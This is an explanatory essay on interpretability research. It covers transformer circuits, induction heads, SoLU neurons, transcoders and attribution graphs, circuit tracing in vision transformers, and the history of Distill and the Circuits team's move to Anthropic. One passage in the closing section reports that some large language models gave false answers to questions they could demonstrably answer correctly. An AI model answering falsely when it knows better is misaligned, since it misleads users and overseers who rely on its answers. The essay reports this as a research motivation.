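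| Part of the InceptionV1 work | In the 2021 framework |
|---|---|
| Weights as the main object of study | Kept |
| Features and circuits as the goal | Kept |
| Interactive figures, with comments from other researchers | Kept |
| Grids of weights between units in neighbouring layers | Replaced with products of weight matrices along a path |
| Fixed filters that combine neighbouring positions | Replaced with attention heads, each split into two parts |
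| A list of units with known meanings | Missing |

To make progress without such a list, the team studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. It also left out biases and layer normalization, which it considered minor simplifications.

### Expanding the network into paths

A language model uses an embedding matrix, W_E, to turn each token into a vector. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to score every possible next token. A model with no layers in between is the product W_U W_E, a table of which tokens tend to follow which. For example, "Barack" would raise the score of "Obama".

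The layers in between communicate through the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so a single entry in a weight matrix means little. The stream is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the 25 earlier MLP layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore avoided interpreting the stream directly. If one layer writes to it through a matrix W_O and a later layer reads from it through W_I, the product W_I W_O, which they called virtual weights, gives the direct connections between the two layers, however far apart they are. The Distill researchers had done something similar when they multiplied through InceptionV1's narrow 1 by 1 convolutions, but they had to ignore a ReLU in between.

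The same idea works for a whole network. Let H₁ and H₂ be the effects of the first and second attention layers, and let I stand for the skip connection that carries the stream past each layer. The model is then

W_U (I + H₂)(I + H₁) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H₁ W_E + W_U H₂ W_E + W_U H₂ H₁ W_E

Each factor on the left is a layer, while the terms on the right are paths from the input to the output, which add up. With 12 heads per layer, H₁ and H₂ are each sums of 12 parts. This gives 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 12 × 12 = 144 paths through a pair of heads, for a total of 169, or 13 × 13.

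This expansion treats the attention patterns as fixed. If every pattern is recorded in one run of the model and held constant in a second, the output becomes a linear function of the input tokens. Elhage and colleagues used this method to measure which terms mattered in a two-layer model. They reran the model with frozen patterns, allowed longer paths each time, and recorded how much the predictions improved. The 144 pairs added little, so most of the improvement came from the 25 shorter paths. The second layer's heads mattered more than the first's.

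That result made the toy model manageable, but the number of terms grows quickly. A network with ViT-Base's 12 layers of 12 heads would have 13¹² terms, or about 23 trillion, even without MLP layers. The team also expected pairs of heads to matter more in larger models.

### Splitting an attention head in two

Each head makes two separate calculations. The first determines where it attends. If x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors of two tokens, the score that decides how much token i attends to token j is

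s(i,j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The second determines what the head moves once it attends there:

output(i) = Σ_j A(i,j) W_O W_V x_j

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the product W_Qᵀ W_K the query-key circuit and W_O W_V the output-value circuit. Multiplying the matrices removes the queries, keys and values from the description, which is convenient because these vectors have no privileged basis.

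In a one-layer model, each vector x is a token's embedding, so both circuits become tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table shows which tokens attend to which. The output-value table shows how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. Together they describe rules about three tokens, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind".

The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", but what it adds to the output depends only on "keep". It therefore makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either preposition, including in the wrong phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights.

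With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so a person can look up individual entries but can't keep the whole table in mind. The team used eigenvalues as a rough summary, because a positive eigenvalue in the output-value table indicates a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied tokens. The measure can mislead, since a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

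The algebra applies equally to a ViT's attention layers, but the tables can't be built in the same way. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so there is no list of possible inputs to use as rows. The outputs are easier to handle because a ViT classifier has a fixed list of classes.

### Tracing an induction head

In a two-layer model, unlike a one-layer model, one attention head can affect where another attends, because the vectors in the second layer already contain information that first-layer heads have moved. In the team's small models, this interaction mostly produced what they named induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

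In the text "red cup lamp red", a first-layer head always attends from each token to the previous one and copies that previous token into a separate part of the later token's vector. A second-layer head then compares the final "red" with these copies.

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous token | Attention score from the last "red" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing | 0 | 0.002 |
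| 2 | cup | red | 6 | 0.993 |
| 3 | lamp | cup | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | red | lamp | 0 | 0.002 |

The scores of 6 and 0 are made up, but they show how a clear match takes nearly all the attention. The second head attends to position 2 because "red" came before it. It then copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "cup" as the next token.

This can be read from the weights. With e_i as the embedding of token i, the part of the attention score that matters is

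e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV e_{j−1}

where W_OV belongs to the first head and W_QK to the second. If the mechanism is right, the product of the two matrices should give high scores when tokens i and j − 1 are the same, and the second head's own output-value circuit should copy. The eigenvalues were strongly positive in both cases for every induction head in the model.

The team also tested the heads on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though this text has no grammar or common phrases. A software bug had affected one diagram in the paper. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit was slightly more complicated than the minimal one above.

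Induction heads are also relevant to the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The second head's attention weights correctly show that the prediction came from "cup", but they don't show that the head attended to "cup" because of the first "red". A gradient-based heatmap may also fail to show this, because of the softmax saturation described earlier.

### Evidence from larger models

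Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Reading the weights was too hard in models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. Every model with more than one layer formed such heads, usually in a short period early in training.

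Some heads that met this definition also did more abstract things. One in the largest model attended to the matching word in another language and helped with translation. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal, even when the words differed.

Other researchers soon found induction heads too. Tom Lieberum identified candidates in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported a more demanding test on two-layer models. Removing a head hurts the model's performance, so his group replaced each head's attention scores with simple handwritten rules and measured how much of the lost performance the rules recovered. For the previous-token head, the rule recovered 99%. For the induction head, exact matching recovered about 65%, and a rule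 that also allowed matches one token further back recovered another 10%. Like the handmade curve detector, this test shows that the explanation accounts for most of the behaviour, and it also measures how much remains unexplained.

More recent papers also describe induction heads as common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* treats their existence as well established and investigates why a model forms several of them and why they appear suddenly.

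The behaviour of induction heads may be more universal than the circuit that produces it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 also builds induction heads in another way. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. This works only in models that add position information to the residual stream. Researchers who found the behaviour in a new model would still have to check the weights to know which mechanism it used.

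### What induction heads are for

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. This difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as the heads formed.

To test whether the heads caused the jump, the team changed the architecture so that each token's key could include the previous token's key:

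k_j ← w k_j + (1 − w) k_{j−1}

The model learns the weight w for each head. This change allows an induction head to form without a separate previous-token head, and one-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team did not run this test on its largest models and called the evidence for them correlational.

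Later experiments support a narrower claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) pointed out that many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups contain mostly different heads, but a head that scores high on one measure tends to score fairly high on the other.

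In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads lowered accuracy on such tasks about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy much more. On the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three other models.

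Induction heads remain important for tasks close to their original function. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced two models to chance at learning artificial token sequences, whereas removing random heads had little effect. But they don't work alone, since *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the MLP layer next to the top induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head itself. The induction circuit described in 2021 is therefore real and widespread, but it explains less of what large models do than its discoverers hoped.

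### Attention as a generalized convolution

The grids of weights in InceptionV1 had helped the Distill team because they showed which positions excited or inhibited a unit. Elhage and colleagues argued that a transformer has a similar structure, with attention heads in place of positions. If w contains the input weights of one MLP neuron in a one-layer model and t_j stands for token j, the neuron's value before its activation function is

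a(i) = w W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i,j) w W_OV,h W_E t_j

The first term gives the effect of the current token. Each head h contributes its own set of weights, which apply to the tokens it attends to.

Suppose a neuron should respond to "York" only after "New". It could have a direct weight of 2 for "York", a weight of 3 for "New" through a head that attends to the previous token, and a bias of −4. "New York" gives 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, while "York" after another word gives −2. This is exactly what a convolution two tokens wide would do. The same holds for any convolution, including the 3 by 3 filter described earlier, which can be written as

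Σ_v A_v W_v

with one head A_v and one set of weights W_v for each offset v.

The exact match with convolution ends when a head's attention pattern depends on the text. If a head attends to the previous verb, that verb may be one token back in one sentence and nine in another, so the head's weights no longer correspond to a fixed position. Researchers can still read the weights as what the previous verb contributes, which is arguably more useful than what a position contributes, but they must first work out that the head finds verbs. In a deeper network, that means tracing the earlier heads and MLP layers that affect its queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues considered treating each head as a set of links in a graph, but found it inelegant to need a different graph for every head.

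Heads are also narrower than filters. A head in ViT-Base can pass on only 64 numbers per token, whereas a convolution can apply a full matrix of weights at each offset. Comparing heads to filters therefore helps organize a transformer's weights, but it doesn't make them as easy to read as a 5 by 5 picture of a curve.

### The missing two thirds

This analysis leaves out the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the weights in each block of a normal transformer. With a residual stream of width d, the four matrices of an attention layer hold about 4d² weights. The MLP layer expands the stream to 4d neurons and projects it back, which takes 8d² weights. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness. They noted that they could explain less than the remaining third because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

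Path expansion doesn't work through an MLP layer because the activation function between its two matrices prevents them from being multiplied together. The obvious alternative was the method used on InceptionV1, which was to work out what each neuron represents, how earlier parts of the network compute it and how later parts use it. There was good reason to expect this to succeed, because MLP neurons have a privileged basis and there are four times as many of them as there are dimensions in the residual stream, which should have reduced the need for features to share neurons.

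The team found most neurons much harder to interpret than those in vision models. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the network, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The team suspected that superposition was the cause. In a note from February 2023, Olah wrote that the team was relieved when other researchers also found that typical neurons in language models had several unrelated meanings.

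The problem may have less to do with MLP layers than with text. As described earlier, people could predict what most excites a ViT's MLP units about as well as they could for a ResNet's channels. The comparison with language models is loose, because choosing between two photographs is easier than writing an explanation from scratch. But it is a reason not to blame the transformer architecture alone for the problem in language models.

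### Redesigning the neurons

If neurons were unreadable because features shared them, a different activation function might discourage sharing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this with a function they called SoLU. GELU is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x), calculated for each neuron separately. SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). But spreading a feature evenly over four neurons shrinks it, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

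The neurons did seem easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalization after SoLU eliminated this performance loss in models with up to about 50 billion parameters. Some members of the team then read about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations.

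| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models let the team understand many neurons in early layers, where it had made almost no progress before. One neuron responded to "die" in German, and others to the same word in Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, the team found a neuron for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The neuron's output weights raised the scores of similar strings, which confirmed the interpretation.

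In the 64-layer model, however, the gain was only about five of the 60 neurons tested in each version, which could easily be due to chance. The team suggested that larger models might represent ideas too sophisticated for raters to recognize in the minute or two they spent on each neuron.

Layer normalization also undid part of what SoLU was meant to achieve. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0), a feature shared by two neurons, into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Layer normalization then rescales this to (1, 1, −1, −1), which has the same length as the rescaled version of (3.8, 0, 0, 0). Layer normalization can therefore restore a shared feature that SoLU has reduced to small activations, and someone who looked only at the clear, strong activations would miss it.

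To check whether layer normalization was preserving features that share neurons, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after layer normalization than before it. The sorting wasn't blind, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier loss of performance. Good performance seems to have depended on shared features, and layer normalization let the models keep some.

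The researchers also later became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. Studies of image networks had the same problem. SoLU also requires training a new model, so it doesn't help interpret existing ones.

In 2022, the team expected that preventing superposition during training would be easier than separating the features afterwards. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) instead separated the features after training, using the sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier.

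## Tracing circuits through MLP layers, in language and then in vision

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave language researchers readable features, but no good way to follow those features through an MLP layer. A typical SAE feature is a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A gradient can show how one feature affects another on a single input, but that effect may differ on another input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that excites a later feature in one sentence. The gradient for that sentence can't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do.

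### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

Their solution was to replace the layer with a transcoder, a wider network with few active features that learns to imitate it. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimizes the prediction error plus the same kind of penalty that SAEs use:

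‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream when it fires. A later feature t reads that stream through its own encoder vector. The direct contribution of an earlier feature s, with activation a_s, is therefore

A(s→t) = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

The dot product is the gradient of t's value, before its ReLU, with respect to a_s. It depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input, while a_s determines how much the connection matters on a particular input. If the information passes through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's attention weight and its output-value matrix.

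To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat the process for each of those. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter language model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. That difference is too small to favour either, but it suggests that transcoders make circuits easier to trace without making features much less interpretable.

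For example, a toy image network might have a wheel feature, a later car feature and an output score for the class "car". The wheel feature fires at 3. The car feature receives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from it and has a bias of −0.5, so it fires at 1.

| Connection | Source activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel to car feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Car feature to score | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheel directly to score | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

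The last two contributions add up to the score, 3.5. Switching off the wheel feature also switches off the car feature, and the score drops to 0.

Researchers call this kind of test activation patching: they replace an internal activation, often with its value from another input, and rerun the network. It needs a separate run for every part they want to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one set of gradients instead. If F is the output and a′ the replacement value, then

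change in F ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a

When a′ is zero, this is the negative of activation times gradient. In the toy network, each unit of wheel activation adds 0.5 to the score directly and 0.5 × 2 = 1 through the car feature, so the estimated drop is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The true drop is 3.5. The estimate is too large because the car feature can't fall below zero, and a gradient taken where the feature is active doesn't reflect that limit.

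### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers using this approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a_k holds the active features at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

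ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} W_{k→l} a_k

This shortens the circuits, because transformers often strengthen the same information over many layers. When the prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. But merging can also hide real steps. In the same example, Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph doesn't show.

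| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the team replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, it still chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

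To study one prompt, the team adds the reconstruction errors back as fixed "error nodes" and freezes the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalization. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only because these steps guarantee it. An attribution graph shows the active features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs, with connections scored as above. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so people group similar features by hand.

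For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas features through Texas features to "Austin", and a more direct one from Dallas to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorized the link between "Dallas" and "Austin" should not produce that output.

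Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Goodfire replicated the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, and Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, reports further replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

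### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention makes the connections linear, but it also removes any explanation of why a head attended where it did. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which the 2021 work on induction heads had explained. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this might count as a regression, and that in many cases frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless".

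The team also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of changing the real model. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. That is fairly strong, but the predictions got much worse many layers after a change. The setup also makes some direct effects almost certain to match the graph, so the informative tests are of effects further along the chain. The team often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, rather than to zero, before the output changed much.

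A graph describes one prompt, whereas the weights of an InceptionV1 circuit apply to every image. Transcoders do have fixed weights between features, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to understand. Many large weights connect features that never fired together in a large sample of text, which suggests interference from superposition. Addition was an exception, as most connections made sense once the team kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. For example, a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The researchers had still mislabelled some of these features when they relied on text examples alone.

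### How much of this came from work on CNNs

Scoring a connection by activation times gradient applies the input × gradient heatmap method inside the network. The Distill team had done much the same in InceptionV1 when it multiplied one layer's activations by their weights to a curve detector, because the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to each input is that input's weight.

Hohman and colleagues had also used the name "attribution graphs" in 2019, for the graphs that their interactive system Summit drew of InceptionV1. Summit's graphs linked channels that mattered for a whole class of images, while Anthropic's link learned features for one prompt.

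Ameisen and colleagues credit Olah and colleagues with the original definition of a circuit, and Dunefsky and colleagues with the core logic of their own graphs. Chatzoudis and colleagues, who brought cross-layer transcoders to ViTs, cite *Zoom In*, feature visualization and network dissection. Neither they nor Ding and colleagues cite Summit. The CNN circuits work therefore has an acknowledged influence on the later graphs, but sharing a name with Summit's graphs does not establish a direct link to them.

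### Transcoders in vision transformers

Circuit work on ViTs began before transcoders arrived. Ameisen and colleagues mention that researchers had adapted attribution patching to vision models. Ding and colleagues list 2024 work by Gandelsman, Balasubramanian, Lepori and their coauthors that splits a ViT's image representation by patch, layer or attention head. Splitting it this way helps locate information, but components this large can serve many purposes at once. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the source of the blind ratings mentioned earlier, instead replaced a ViT's computations with sparse features. Ding and colleagues also list a 2026 paper on circuit tracing in models that combine images and text.

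In April 2026, Chatzoudis and colleagues tested whether cross-layer transcoders could stand in for the MLP layers of two CLIP image encoders. They trained the transcoders on three image datasets and measured CLIP's accuracy after the replacement. These are the results for ViT-B/32 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the original model scored 80.4%:

| MLP layers replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
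|---|---|---|
| Last two | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last five | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| All twelve | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The class-token result understates how much the transcoders miss, because the original MLP layers still processed ViT-B/32's 49 patch tokens, which supplied the class token with information. A better measure is the loss of more than 11 percentage points when the team replaced the MLP layers for all tokens. Ordinary transcoders scored slightly higher in this fuller test, at 70.1%, so the cross-layer design did not improve accuracy. ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, lost less accuracy, with its best version falling only from 84.3% to 83.1%.

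The team then measured how much each layer's features contributed to the reconstruction of later MLP outputs. For patch tokens, most of the contribution came from the same layer, while the class token drew on many earlier ones. Removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution to the last MLP output lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9% on the ImageNet subset, but only from 43.3% to 43.0% on COCO, a set of everyday scenes. Keeping only the top four layers' contributions preserved accuracy on both. These tests changed only the final MLP output, so they don't show which layers the whole network needs. The scores rank layers rather than connections between features, and the team leaves attention to future work.

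### Circuits for abstract concepts

Ding and colleagues traced connections between individual features. They hypothesized that a ViT, which has mostly learned from concrete descriptions, recognizes anger through concrete signs such as fire or an upset face.

They trained a transcoder with 49,152 features for each of the 12 MLP layers in a CLIP ViT-B/32, and did the same for DINOv2. Replacing all of CLIP's MLP layers with the transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. They then traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 icons, using the same connection score as Anthropic. The circuits averaged 162 features and ranged from 16 to 643.

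The team ranks the features by passing credit back from the output through the positive connections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does nearly the same in ReLU networks, though the paper doesn't cite it.

Features for colours and simple shapes received the most credit at every depth, and the share for objects, abstract ideas and text grew gradually in later layers. When an icon contained the written name of its concept, CLIP often used a separate route from visual features to text features. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without captions. Human raters judged 300 of the strongest links between a concrete feature and an abstract concept. Where most raters agreed, they judged the feature to be specifically related to the concept in 74.6% of links, compared with 22.9% of deliberately mismatched pairs.

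To test whether the circuits affected the prediction, the team added random noise to features on the strongest paths. At the highest noise level, the average effect was equivalent to dividing the probability of the right concept by about 4 when the selected features carried 10% of the credit, and by about 30 when they carried 90%. Adding noise to the same number of random features outside the circuit made almost no difference. But these random features weren't matched for activity, and about 95% of all features are silent for a given icon, so equally active features would make a fairer comparison.

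The circuits did less well in the recovery test. When the team kept a circuit and disrupted everything else, the output was no better than with a random circuit of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of outside features recovered about half of the original score, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. Ding and colleagues describe this as a small complement, but there are nearly 590,000 features in total. If the percentage refers to all features outside the circuit, 4% is about 23,600, or roughly four fifths of those active on a typical icon. Restoring outside features did not help when a random circuit replaced the real one, so the traced features do seem to matter, though they are far from a complete explanation.

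### Comparison with the InceptionV1 circuits

Ding and colleagues describe the mechanistic study of ViTs as "still emerging", and their own results support that description.

| | Curve circuits in InceptionV1 | Abstract-concept circuits in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A family of ten units, on any image | One prediction on one image |
| Position in the image | A weight for every relative position | Averaged over patches |
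| Negative connections | Included | Left out |
| Feature names | Checked by hand in several ways | Assigned automatically |
| Main causal test | A working copy written by hand | Noise added to features, with random controls |

The ViT study covers far more examples, and its interventions are more systematic than the few edits the Distill team reported. But the InceptionV1 work went deeper by explaining how the network builds a long curve from short ones. A ViT circuit might link fire and redness to "angry", but it can't show how the network recognizes fire, because the method averages over positions and leaves out negative connections. Unlike the CLIP circuits, the handmade curve detector also worked on its own.

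Circuit analysis therefore survived only as an idea on ViTs. Researchers still look for features joined by understandable connections, and they score those connections much as the Distill team did. But they now learn the features with a separate network and usually trace them one input at a time, instead of reading a mechanism from the model's own weights.

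## Distill's closure and the researchers' move to language models

The last article in the Circuits thread appeared in April 2021, with most of InceptionV1 still unexplained. In July, Distill, the journal that had published the thread, stopped accepting submissions. By December, Chris Olah, who had led the project, was publishing on transformer language models. Neither the dates nor the researchers' own explanations support the conclusion that vision transformers, which were spreading at the same time, ended CNN interpretability and so led the journal to close.

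### A journal run by volunteers

Shan Carter and Chris Olah, then both at Google Brain, announced Distill in March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and others. Conferences and journals had no way to publish interactive diagrams, so people who made them got little academic credit. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah discussed another aim, which was to reduce what he called "research debt" by publishing unusually clear explanations of existing results. The format suited interpretability, where much of the evidence is pictures that readers may want to explore. Distill published *Feature Visualization* in its first year and the Circuits thread from 2020.

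The journal was soon in difficulty. By August 2018, it had published only 12 papers, though it reported over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper (Distill, 2018). Few researchers had the design skills its articles required, so the editors helped them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article on top of the editors' own jobs. The editors then had to decide whether to accept articles they had helped with, and some authors waited a long time for a decision. The journal dropped its mentoring policy that year, but the problems continued.

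### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that "may be extended indefinitely". On its home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the journal now describes the hiatus as indefinite and gives its own dates as 2016 to 2021, starting some months before its formal launch.

The editors said that several volunteers had burned out, and they partly blamed Distill's conflicting goals. Editors wanted to help authors but also had to reject some of them. Some editors contributed so much to an article that the authors offered to make them co-authors, which would have disqualified them from judging it. Editors also wrote many of Distill's articles. Critics saw this as self-promotion, and the editors avoided publishing several articles of their own that they considered valuable.

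Distill's editors had also stopped believing a journal was necessary. In their experience, journal publication didn't persuade conservative institutions to take good interactive work seriously, and open-minded ones didn't require it. The main obstacle for authors was the effort of producing such work, which a journal couldn't remove. The editors recommended that most people publish on their own websites instead.

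None of these reasons involves transformers. The editors had described the workload and the conflict between mentoring and judging in 2018, more than two years before the ViT preprint. They allowed existing threads to continue during the hiatus, so the closure didn't prevent anyone from adding to the Circuits thread, which had already gone over two months without a new article.

Olah's change of job may still have played a part. He and Nick Cammarata, his co-author on the Circuits articles, helped draft the announcement, which says that the hiatus would free the editors for new projects. Even if his move did contribute, that wouldn't mean Distill closed because CNNs were losing ground.

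### What happened to the Circuits group

*Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) lists nine authors for the whole project. Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, a company focused on the safety of large models. Dario Amodei, who also left OpenAI for Anthropic, later called Olah one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding what happens inside neural networks.

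The thread continued briefly at OpenAI without him. *Curve Circuits* appeared on 30 January 2021 and *Visualizing Weights* five days later, although much of the work may have been finished before he left.

Most of the nine Circuits authors don't seem to have followed Olah to Anthropic at first. In the comments on Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Howie Lempel used public information to name 13 people who had gone from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Olah is the only Circuits author among them. Lempel warned that the list was incomplete, so someone missing from it may still have moved. Shan Carter had joined Anthropic by April 2024, when its *Circuits Updates* (2024) listed him as an author.

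OpenAI returned to this kind of research after Olah left, but like his new company, it studied language models. In 2023 it used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. More recently, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* described mechanistic interpretability as less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that models write out, but potentially more complete.

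### The case for studying language models

Olah's last image project at OpenAI already involved language. The group found units in CLIP that respond to the same idea in several forms. One fires for the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "banana". In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, he said the model was "almost doing linguistic processing" and that the project would have been impossible without access to a state-of-the-art model.

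That need for access was central to his case for Anthropic. He expected companies to keep building larger models whatever he did, and he thought large models had problems that researchers couldn't study in small ones. For example, some of the largest language models gave false answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Smaller models had too much trouble producing coherent text for anyone to observe this.

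Olah estimated that safety researchers who waited for other people's models would work one to three years behind. The delay might be as short as six months inside a company that trained such models, and longest in academic laboratories with few graphics cards. He wanted to study models where people were building them.

A safety company that trains large models may speed up the race it worries about. Olah took this risk seriously, but he thought access to such models made safety research so much more effective that the risk was worth taking. He suggested a factor of 20 as an illustrative guess. He also argued that the company could limit the harm by avoiding flashy demonstrations, which might encourage others to invest.

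This argument is about size and danger, and it would have been just as strong if CNNs had remained dominant in vision. Olah treated the transformer itself as a technical problem. He said the circuits approach would have to include attention heads, which had no counterpart in the CNNs he had studied, but he saw no fundamental reason it should fail. His team had traced a couple of simple circuits by then, and he said the work "seems quite easy". That was too optimistic, since the team had made little progress on MLP layers by the end of the year.

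Some researchers have since argued that the field should pay more attention to images. Image models can do impressive things while being much smaller than language models, so there is less to explain. Pictures also contain a lot of structure that people recognize but have no words for, and studying it might discourage researchers from looking only for concepts they can already name. Others reply that interpretability first has to prove useful somewhere, and that language is as good a place as any to try.

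### A thread without a journal

In December 2021, Olah and his colleagues launched the Transformer Circuits Thread on their own website. Anthropic explained there that the team would previously have submitted its articles to Distill. Because the journal was on hiatus, the team followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who published interactive papers on separate websites. Distill's editors had recommended this approach five months earlier.

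The new thread kept the old one's aim and interactive articles, but its subject was transformer language models. It also published exercises, informal videos and notes on the team's software. From 2023 it added short updates on unfinished work, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. These updates were an improvement on Distill, whose editors had worried in 2018 that their high standards discouraged people from sharing early results.

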